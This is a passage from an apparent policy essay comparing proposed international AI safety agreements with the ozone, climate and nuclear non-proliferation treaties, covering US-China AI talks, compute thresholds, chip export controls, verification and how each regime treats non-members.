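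China's leaders speak more warmly of international rules. In July, Xi Jinping said no single country should dominate AI and urged countries to cooperate. In November, he told Trump that their countries should work together against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the two powers as opposed at the Security Council, where White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against a drift toward "global governance". But China did not endorse the September call, and its general support for cooperation has not committed it to any limit on its own developers.

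### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have made some progress on their own. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out American export controls on chips.

Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their Washington summit later that week, agreeing on a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The first session was due in November. Trump ruled out anything further, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).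 Published comparisons of public models put the gap at three to eight months.

An alert channel is easy to accept because it slows neither country's progress in AI. Getting either government to use it is harder, since a warning may reveal that one of its own developers has lost control of a model. Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. No public account of the November session appears to have come out by early December.

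Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement of this. Neither government has explained how it would check that the other complies, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

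On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, without saying what they would contain or when negotiations would start (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). This was a change from his September speech. But he had again opposed any "globalist" regulation at the Shenzhen summit, so he seems to object less to an agreement with China than to an institution that could overrule the United States. He and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

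### Four designs

The September call left the details to later negotiations. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the appeals made at the UN that week but said the urgency required practical solutions. Researchers and one chief executive had already proposed several.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier proposals and drew up a conditional treaty. Any training run above a set amount of computing would need close oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's management and information security. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would supervise the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

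In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that regulation met an international standard. Certified countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate. They base the proposal partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

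The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could still use existing AI that is safe.

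Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes a strategy rather than a treaty. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy.

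| Design | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | Member states and their developers | Training above a computing threshold; a pause if audits find unacceptable risk | No penalty in its central terms |
| Certification | Certified states, which regulate their own companies | The standard applies to civilian AI; a failed assessment costs a state its certificate | Loss of export markets and of access to chips |
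| Superintelligence agreement | Member states, above all the United States and China | Training above 10²⁴ operations, or banned research | Loss of chips, then sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force |
| Coalition of democracies | Members, in their dealings with adversaries | Being an adversary, whatever its safety record | Loss of chips and a military disadvantage |

### What an outsider gains by joining

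The case for joining a ban depends on how dangerous a government thinks the technology is. Suppose every other country has stopped and one government must decide whether to carry on. It values getting superintelligence first at 20 and a disaster at −100. If it puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent, carrying on is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4, so it joins the ban without any pressure. If it puts the chance at 5 per cent, carrying on is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14, and only a penalty above 14 would make it join. The expected value of carrying on is zero when the chance of disaster is about 17 per cent.

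Getting the United States and China to join is a bigger obstacle for the superintelligence agreement than ordinary free-riding. If both joined, they could put enormous pressure on everyone else, because they have most of the leading developers and great influence over the chip supply. Nobody could put comparable pressure on them, so they would join only if they feared the technology enough. Trump calls it "almost completely good". The institute's researchers accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

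A sceptical government gives up less under a conditional treaty. The government that puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent expects a perfect audit to clear its model 95 per cent of the time and stop it otherwise. Joining is then worth 19, compared with 14 for carrying on without audits. Joining would still be better if the auditors mistakenly stopped some safe models, as long as they stopped fewer than about a quarter of them. Governments that disagree about the technology's dangers could therefore sign the same treaty, provided that they all trusted the auditors.

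A country could audit its own AI developers without joining a treaty. Membership adds the assurance that its rivals face the same audits, which is of little use if the most important rival stays out. An outsider could also keep training AI models while the members paused. Scholefield and colleagues treat incentives to join as a separate question from the treaty's rules, but the treaty would probably need such incentives if either leading power refused to sign.

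Certification offers a more direct incentive, because an uncertified country loses customers. The threat would be strong against a medium-sized exporter that sells mostly to certified countries, but hard to believe against China. Many manufacturers now use AI somewhere in design or production, so a strict import ban could cover most Chinese goods, and the importing countries would suffer shortages and higher prices. Unlike the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club, a ban brings in no revenue to offset these losses. Members could limit the ban to AI models and services, which would cost them less but also put less pressure on China.

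Amodei's coalition would attract friendly countries that have no frontier developer, because they would gain access to the best AI in return for their support. The policy can delay Chinese developers, but it gives China much less reason to change its safety practices, because a stricter testing law in Beijing would not restore its access to chips. Amodei hopes that the coalition's adversaries will eventually prefer accepting its terms to competing with a stronger opponent.

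Delaying rivals may still be useful, since a longer lead would give American companies more time for safety work. But Amodei's proposed coalition wouldn't require its members to use the time that way. A government could easily keep the export controls without being more cautious. Trump, for example, treats the American lead as a reason not to slow down at all.

### Whether members could bear the penalty

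Three of the four designs rely on withholding chips, and recent American policy gives some idea of the drawbacks and effects of doing so. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected such rentals to provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

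If the United States stopped both completely and China could not replace them, Chinese developers would lose about 40 per cent of their expected computing power. A training run that would have taken six months using all of that computing power would then take ten. The delay would be serious, but a determined government could still give its best project priority over everything else.

China can also retaliate. After Trump raised tariffs in 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths, metals required for many high-technology products. On 24 November 2026, it extended a pause on its export restrictions for gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment. The Straits Times interprets this as a signal that Beijing will keep to the trade truce for now but could still act if the new chip rules hurt Chinese companies. A coalition could better withstand such pressure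 if its members found other suppliers beforehand and agreed to compensate any member China singled out.

American officials have also disagreed about the penalty. According to KJZZ, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent takes a harder line. Trump said he would accept selling none but would prefer to sell older ones. An outsider that expects its opponents to lose patience has a reason to hold out, even when giving in would harm it less than a permanent boycott.

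Trump objects that a complete ban would lead China to make its own chips. There is some evidence for this. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, while they try to build their own. He also thinks they are probably many years behind, though he is hardly neutral, since he belongs to the government that imposes the controls. If he is right, a boycott could work for several years but would weaken as Chinese factories improved.

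The superintelligence agreement deals with this problem by including China from the start. Its members would monitor chip factories and data centres in both China and the United States, so the same rules would cover both countries' chips. Amodei's coalition would exclude China, giving it a strong reason to build the chip factories that would end the coalition's advantage.

### Verification

Large training runs are fairly easy to find because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The superintelligence agreement would also cover much smaller operations, requiring any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be registered and monitored. Sixteen H100s running at full theoretical speed would take about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could not secretly exceed it in a reasonable time with a single cluster just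 below the registration threshold. Linking many small clusters would be much faster, so inspectors would also need to know where the chips had gone.

The ban on research is harder to check. A better training method may exist only in a few people's heads and some lines of code, and it could make a model below the computing limit as dangerous as one above it. The institute's researchers would combine legal bans with several kinds of verification, but they acknowledge that advances in AI or in how people develop it could make the agreement less effective. Members could respond by lowering the limit, but this would restrict more harmless work.

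Scholefield and colleagues face a similar problem with their threshold, and they propose a flexible treaty that governments can adjust as research improves. Its auditing network could build on existing work. The Paris declaration recognises an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, and the British and American institutes have tested a Chinese model together. But that model had open weights, so the institutes could test it without the developer's cooperation. The treaty would require companies to open their unreleased models and security arrangements to foreign scrutiny, which is far more sensitive.

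Certification requires less intrusion, because the international body mainly examines a country's laws and regulators. But a government could have excellent rules and quietly exempt a company it favours. The design also covers only civilian AI, which makes it easier for states to accept, but a government could move a dangerous project into a military laboratory and keep its certificate.

### Legitimacy with the countries left out

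The September call asked for better oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". A coalition that withholds chips could widen that gap. Amodei would share the benefits with a growing number of countries, but only if they supported a political programme. Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a democracy, endorsed the call. A safety agreement that excluded such countries would lose partners that have already asked for common rules.

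Trager and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting any country earn a certificate, whatever its form of government. The standard could still favour those who wrote it. A country without a testing institute would find it much harder to pass than the United States or Britain, so certification could hardly be fair unless every region had access to expertise, as the call demands.

Under the superintelligence agreement, most countries would give up very little at first, since few could afford a training run above 10²⁴ operations. In return, they would get some protection from a disaster they could not prevent alone. But they would also have to accept a limit that the two leading powers negotiated after training the most capable models, and those powers could keep using any existing models they judged safe.

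A further objection concerns the use of force against countries that refuse to join, which the UN Charter allows only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The institute's researchers propose that members treat the development of superintelligence anywhere as a threat to their own security, but many governments would not accept that attacking a data centre is self-defence if its owner had not attacked anyone. The United States and China could instead ask the Council for authorisation, and would need to persuade the other permanent members, Russia, Britain and France, not to veto the request.

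## Ozone and climate: two ways of giving countries different duties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, insulating foams and aerosol sprays. The treaty's members put pressure on countries outside it through trade rather than threats of force. Governments later negotiated two agreements on greenhouse gases, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

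Under all three agreements, rich countries are expected to do more than poor ones. The UN climate convention of 1992, the parent treaty of the two climate agreements, calls this principle "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every country has to help, but those that did more to cause the problem, or can better afford to solve it, should do more. The United States has produced nearly a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide emissions since 1850, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). The principle leaves open how long poorer countries may do less, and who pays when they have to do more.

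### Delay, money and a trade ban

Under Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, a developing country qualifies for lighter duties if it uses less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and related chemicals per person a year. The original 1987 text, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), gave these countries ten extra years to make their cuts. They could increase their use in the meantime, but not above 0.3 kilograms per person.

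The amended text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required richer countries to end ordinary CFC use by 1996 and Article 5 countries to end it by 2010. The gap grew to 14 years because richer countries brought their own deadline forward from 2000, while the ten-year delay still ran from the older date. In 2016, the parties added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products and don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. These limits also start later for poorer countries:

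| | Richer countries | Most Article 5 countries | Article 5 countries with extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of ordinary CFC use | 1996 | 2010 | 2010 |
| First limit on HFCs | 2019 or 2020 | 2024 | 2028 |
| Final HFC limit, as a share of the country's baseline | 15 per cent from 2036 | 20 per cent from 2045 | 15 per cent from 2047 |

Poorer countries still faced the cost of new equipment. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years and could grow by $80 million if more countries joined. Under the treaty text in UNEP's *Article 5*, poorer countries' compliance depends on richer countries providing finance and technology. If a poorer country reports that it can't comply because this help is inadequate, the parties may not start non-compliance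 procedures against it before their next meeting.

The trade rules are in Article 4. Parties had to ban CFC imports from non-parties from 1990 and CFC exports to them from 1993. They also drew up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and banned imports of those from non-parties. They had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and could not offer new subsidies for such exports, though equipment for recycling CFCs or making substitutes was exempt.

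These penalties depend on what a country does as well as whether it has joined. The parties can exempt an outsider that proves it meets all the treaty's limits. But a party that hasn't accepted the limits on a newly added chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical. A country that joined to keep trading in CFCs therefore risked another ban if it ignored later additions.

A numerical example shows how the three measures fit together. Suppose a developing country would gain 2 from ending its CFC use immediately but would have to spend 10 on new factories. Joining would leave it 8 worse off. If it can wait ten years, its old factories wear out and substitutes become cheaper. The switch then costs 4, but the gain falls to 1 because it comes later, so the country would still be 3 worse off. If the fund pays the 4, the country gains 1 by joining.

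A trade ban that makes outsiders lose 4 would also persuade the country to accept the delayed terms, under which it would lose only 3. But the country would then be worse off than if the treaty didn't exist, and would have good reason to resent it. Without the delay, the ban would fail, because the country would lose 8 by joining. When the treaty combines all three measures, the country gains 1 if it joins and loses 4 if it stays out.

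The order in which countries joined fits this account. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992, after richer countries had promised the money. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in February 1992, before the ban on products took effect. These dates can't prove what persuaded each government, but the ten-year delay alone had not been enough to get China or India to join.

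Two other provisions helped. The treaty had a minimum participation clause, which required ratifications from 11 countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption. The parties can also tighten existing limits for everyone without a new round of ratifications. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the Article 5 countries and most of the richer countries that vote. Neither group can therefore impose a stricter timetable on the other.

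### The phase-out

Every country has ratified the treaty, which is rare according to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The parties have eliminated nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals it bans. If current policies stay in place, WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

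The recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and weather can hide the recovery in any one year. The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade, mainly because of unusual winds over the Antarctic. In ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the atmosphere still held as much of these chemicals as in 2000.

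The treaty's largest gap is its exemption for feedstocks, the controlled chemicals that factories use up in making other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators exempted them because they assumed only 0.5 per cent would escape into the air. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the paper's findings that about 3.6 per cent escapes and that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

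### Detecting and stopping illegal CFC-11

According to CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, the first known substantive violation of the treaty involved CFC-11, which was once common in insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the last deadline for phasing it out passed in 2010. The amount in the atmosphere should then have fallen faster and faster as less was left in old foam to leak out. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that it fell steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast.

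Their measurements came from remote sites around the world. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, which pointed to new emissions in the north, since air takes time to mix across the equator. At an observatory in Hawaii, air samples with more CFC-11 also began to contain more of other industrial gases. The researchers used wind patterns to trace these samples back to eastern Asia.

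In a simple model, the increase was about 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000, or 25 per cent. Changes in atmospheric circulation might account for up to half of that. Montzka and colleagues also considered whether old foam was leaking faster, but the rate of release would have had to double within 15 years, and demolition of old buildings should have raised emissions first in countries such as the United States, where they were falling. Unreported production was the most likely explanation.

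Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used atmospheric measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to narrow down the source of the rise in emissions. They found that eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, and nobody has located the rest.

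China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to build a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, reported that global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 per cent, between 2018 and 2019, returning to about their level before the increase. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that annual emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes lower than in 2014–2017.

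Exposure and enforcement probably caused much of the decline in CFC-11 emissions, but the timing is not entirely clear. Emissions of two chemicals associated with CFC-11 production fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production declined during 2017 and 2018, partly before the first paper came out in May 2018. Chinese inspectors also found far less illegal production than the atmospheric measurements implied. New foam will keep releasing CFC-11 for years, but both teams think the ozone layer's recovery will not be delayed much if the decline lasts.

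The scientists could detect the violation from outside China because CFC-11 has almost no natural source and spreads around the world. They did not need China's permission or accurate reports from its factories. Several years still passed between the first extra emissions and the first published report of them.

### Kyoto's list of countries with targets

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits only for richer and former communist countries. They were to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had to report on their emissions but had no targets. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto set no date for binding limits on developing countries to begin.

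Developing countries had a strong argument for having no targets. Richer countries had caused most of the accumulated emissions and grown wealthy while doing so. But Kyoto based its list of countries with targets on one from 1992, and had no automatic rule for adding countries that became richer or started to emit much more. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide while it still had no target.

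In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also setting new commitments for developing countries in the same period. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it. In 2001, President George W. Bush rejected it, saying that it exempted 80 per cent of the world and would seriously harm the American economy.

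Canada did ratify the Kyoto Protocol, with a target 6 per cent below its 1990 emissions, but its emissions rose well above the 1990 level. In December 2011, the government announced that Canada would withdraw. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on emission credits from other countries, and that Kyoto could not work without the two largest emitters, the United States and China. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, just before the first commitment period ended.

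Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent, and could not sell emission credits in the meantime. But it could avoid this penalty by leaving with a year's notice, as Canada did, or by declining a target for the next period. The agreement had no trade ban or other penalty for outsiders that would have deterred either choice.

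The countries that did not abandon their targets met them, though nine had to buy credits. Many former communist countries met theirs easily because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. Japan, Russia and New Zealand then refused targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, and the remaining targets covered less than 15 per cent of world emissions.

### Leakage through trade

A country can meet an emissions target by producing less steel and cement at home and importing more. Its own emissions fall, but emissions rise in the country that makes the goods. This is called carbon leakage, and Kyoto left ample opportunity for it by setting targets for some countries and not others.

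In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr looked for carbon leakage in trade among 40 countries between 1995 and 2007. They estimated the carbon dioxide released in making the traded goods, including their materials and parts, and compared how trade changed when only one country in a pair took on a Kyoto target. Countries with targets imported about 8 per cent more of this carbon from countries without them, and the goods they imported became about 3 per cent more carbon-intensive.

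The 8 per cent refers to carbon in imports, not the share of emission cuts that leakage cancelled. Aichele and Felbermayr's earlier paper, *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), addresses the total effect more directly. A country's footprint includes the emissions from everything its people consume, wherever it was made. They found that Kyoto targets reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but did not reduce footprints, because imports made up the difference.

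Governments that ratified Kyoto may have differed from others in ways that also affected emissions. To reduce this problem, Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on targets. Governments that accept one demanding treaty are more likely to accept another, and the court should have no direct effect on a country's steel imports. But China's exports boomed after it joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, around the time many countries ratified Kyoto, and no statistical method can completely separate the effects of the two events. The results are good evidence that leakage occurred, but weaker evidence that it cancelled all of Kyoto's benefits.

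### Paris makes the plans binding

Under the Paris Agreement, every party must submit a national climate plan every five years, take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and report on its emissions and progress. Each country sets its own target, and the agreement does not legally require the country to meet it. The committee that oversees compliance cannot impose penalties.

In the final hours of negotiation, a draft said that developed countries "shall" take the lead by setting emission targets for their whole economies. American negotiators insisted on "should", because a binding target would probably have required Senate approval. Richer countries still have a binding duty to help pay for climate action in poorer ones, but the agreement doesn't say how much each must give.

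The plans are far too weak for the agreement's goals, which are to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. According to the UN Environment Programme's latest report, summarised in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), even the least harmful path still available would exceed 1.5°C for decades before temperatures fell again. That path would require the world to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the cut would be only 11 to 15 per cent if every country carried out its latest pledge in full.

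Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and the pledges to about 2.6°C. The gap between the two looks smaller than it did a year earlier, mostly because the United States has left. The report no longer counts the US pledge and uses the country's weaker current policies instead.

The second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. Climate Action Tracker, a research group, estimates that it will add 0.1°C to global warming (The Brussels Times, *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter*, 2026). American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, the largest increase of any country (NDTV, *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, 2026).

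The United States is also leaving the UN climate convention, effective 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). Barack Obama and Joe Biden both relied on the Senate's approval of that convention to join Paris without a new vote, so returning could be harder next time. At the November climate summit in Turkey, which the US government did not attend, American lawmakers and governors promised that their country would return (Volcovici, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, 2026).

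### Why supporters prefer Paris to Kyoto

Supporters of the Paris Agreement argue that loose targets for nearly all emissions can achieve more than strict targets for a small and shrinking share. China and India have submitted targets under Paris but had none under Kyoto. This answers part of the American objection to Kyoto. It should also reduce leakage, because if a factory moves to another country, its emissions will usually still count towards a national target. But a target won't prevent leakage if it is so loose that the new country can meet it even with the factory's emissions.

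The agreement has also survived its largest defection better than Kyoto did. The Brussels Times reports that nearly every other country has stayed, including Argentina under Javier Milei, a political ally of Trump. A government that dislikes its target can stay in the agreement, submit a modest plan, keep reporting, and let a later government aim higher. Canada's government, by contrast, would have faced a large bill if it had stayed in Kyoto.

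The UN Environment Programme credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering projections of future warming (Balkan Green Energy News, *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*, 2025). Renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as experts expected when countries adopted the agreement, and solar power seven times as fast (Scripps News, *UN report calls out US emissions*, 2026). Some of that growth would have happened anyway because solar panels became so cheap. National plans may have helped create the demand that lowered prices, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement.

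Countries also join readily when they can choose their own duties, as Barrett's warning about weak treaties suggests, but they still have an incentive to free-ride. The Paris Agreement may be better than the Kyoto Protocol, but the United States left it even though its legal obligations were light. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the climate convention and other bodies the country was leaving wasteful, badly run or a threat to American sovereignty, and a softer target could not resolve those complaints.

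### Why poorer countries' lighter duties caused less resentment in Montreal

| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer countries | Early phase-out dates | Binding targets | Their own targets; expected to lead |
| Poorer countries | Later phase-out dates | No targets | Their own targets |
| Money for poorer countries | Fund pays the extra costs | Credits for individual projects, and some funds | Richer countries must help, without fixed shares |
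| Outsiders | Trade bans | No penalty | No penalty |
| Membership | Every country | United States never joined; Canada left | Nearly every country; United States left twice |

Under the Montreal Protocol, a manufacturer in Ohio could see when its competitor in India would have to stop using CFCs. The Kyoto Protocol offered no such assurance, so the competitor might gain permanently from cheaper energy. A temporary advantage is easier to accept when countries' duties converge on a timetable, especially if countries not yet required to make cuts cannot expand production freely in the meantime. Montreal limited that expansion by capping use per person.

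The two treaties also used money differently. The Montreal fund helped countries meet a duty that would become binding. Kyoto let companies in developing countries earn credits by cutting emissions voluntarily. Some Chinese and Indian factories earned far more from destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant, than they spent on destroying it, which gave them a reason to keep producing the refrigerant. The Montreal parties have since made it a duty to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable.

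Few companies produced CFCs. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply, so a small number of governments and company boards could change most of the market. But carbon dioxide comes from almost every power station, car and steelworks, and a trade ban on everything made with fossil fuels would cover most of world trade. Nordhaus proposed a small general tariff for his climate club partly because it avoids calculating the carbon in each product.

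The AI certification scheme that Trager, Harack and colleagues propose would restrict trade with countries outside it, much as the ozone treaty did, and frontier AI, like CFCs, has few producers. But customs officers could recognise a refrigerator that contained CFCs, whereas AI may have helped make almost any product without leaving a trace in it. A refrigerator maker could also switch to another coolant and keep selling refrigerators, while a developer that gives up a more capable model loses the capability its customers wanted.

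### Whether cheap substitutes explain Montreal's success

Sceptics think the treaty's clever design mattered much less than the low cost of giving up CFCs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this case in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). American officials had estimated that phasing out CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country acted. The United States therefore had no reason to free-ride. The Kyoto Protocol, by the estimate Sunstein uses, would have cost it $325 billion for benefits of $12 billion.

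The Senate's behaviour supports him. It approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988, even though developing countries had ten more years to comply. Nine years later it objected to giving the same countries more time on climate change. If different duties were the main problem, the Senate should have objected both times. The estimate for Kyoto counts only benefits to Americans and uses old figures for climate damage, but the contrast in costs would still be large with newer figures.

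Low costs help explain why the United States acted, but they explain much less about why other countries did. India and China had less skin cancer to prevent and growing demand for refrigerators, and they joined only after richer countries had promised to pay. Regulation also helped produce the substitutes, because a company won't spend heavily on a new coolant if its competitors can keep selling the old, cheaper one. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new limits seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986 as an international agreement became more likely.

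The availability of substitutes did not ensure that manufacturers used them. When the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, spoke to Chinese foam makers in 2018, many said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked well. Emissions fell only after scientists exposed the increase and the authorities acted. The growing use of exempt feedstocks also suggests that manufacturers don't always switch when they can, though many of those chemicals go into products for which no good alternative process exists.

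A treaty with the same delay, fund and trade bans would therefore probably have failed if giving up CFCs had cost as much as giving up coal and oil. Richer countries would have had to pay far more into the fund, and the trade bans would have needed to hurt outsiders far more to make joining worthwhile. But if there had been affordable substitutes and no treaty, rich countries might well have stopped using CFCs while production moved to countries that still used them.

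## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: two classes of state

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate disarmament and bars all other members from having them. It sets no date by which both groups must follow the same rules, unlike the Montreal Protocol, which gave poorer countries more time but eventually required every country to give up the same chemicals. Even so, 191 states belong to the NPT, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*.

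### The bargain

A state counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. A country that tested its first device later can join only as an unarmed state. The main duties, in the text that the UN's disarmament office publishes as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, are:

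- Article I forbids the five to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help an unarmed state make them.
- Article II forbids the other members to make or acquire nuclear weapons.
- Article III requires unarmed members to accept safeguards, meaning checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear material.
- Article IV recognises every member's right to civil nuclear technology and asks those that can to help others develop it.
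- Article VI requires all members, armed and unarmed, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The treaty sets much more precise duties for unarmed states than for armed ones. An unarmed state that secretly turns reactor fuel into a bomb has clearly broken the treaty, but an armed state can build another hundred warheads and say that it is still willing to negotiate disarmament. In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised that the duty to negotiate includes bringing the negotiations to a conclusion, but its opinion was not binding. The unarmed states also can't amend the treaty by themselves, because an amendment needs the approval of all five armed states.

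An unarmed state still benefits from the treaty, because inspections can help keep its rivals unarmed too. Suppose two rival neighbours are each considering a bomb. A state that builds one alone gains 2 and its neighbour loses 6, but if both build one, each loses 4. Without inspections, each does better by building, whatever the other does. If inspectors can detect a weapons programme early enough for the neighbour to build a bomb too, a state that starts building can expect to lose 4 instead of gaining 2, so both do better by staying unarmed.

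### Inspections and export rules

Each member without nuclear weapons signs a binding safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements. They use seals and cameras to check that nothing moves between visits. They aim to notice in time if enough material for one bomb goes missing, which the agency takes to be 8 kilograms for plutonium.

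This system works best at sites that a government has declared. Iraq had a safeguards agreement in the 1980s but ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, sometimes at a few hours' notice. The protocol is optional but binds the states that ratify it. More than 140 have done so, while others, such as Brazil, have refused. States without nuclear weapons can therefore face quite different inspections under the same treaty.

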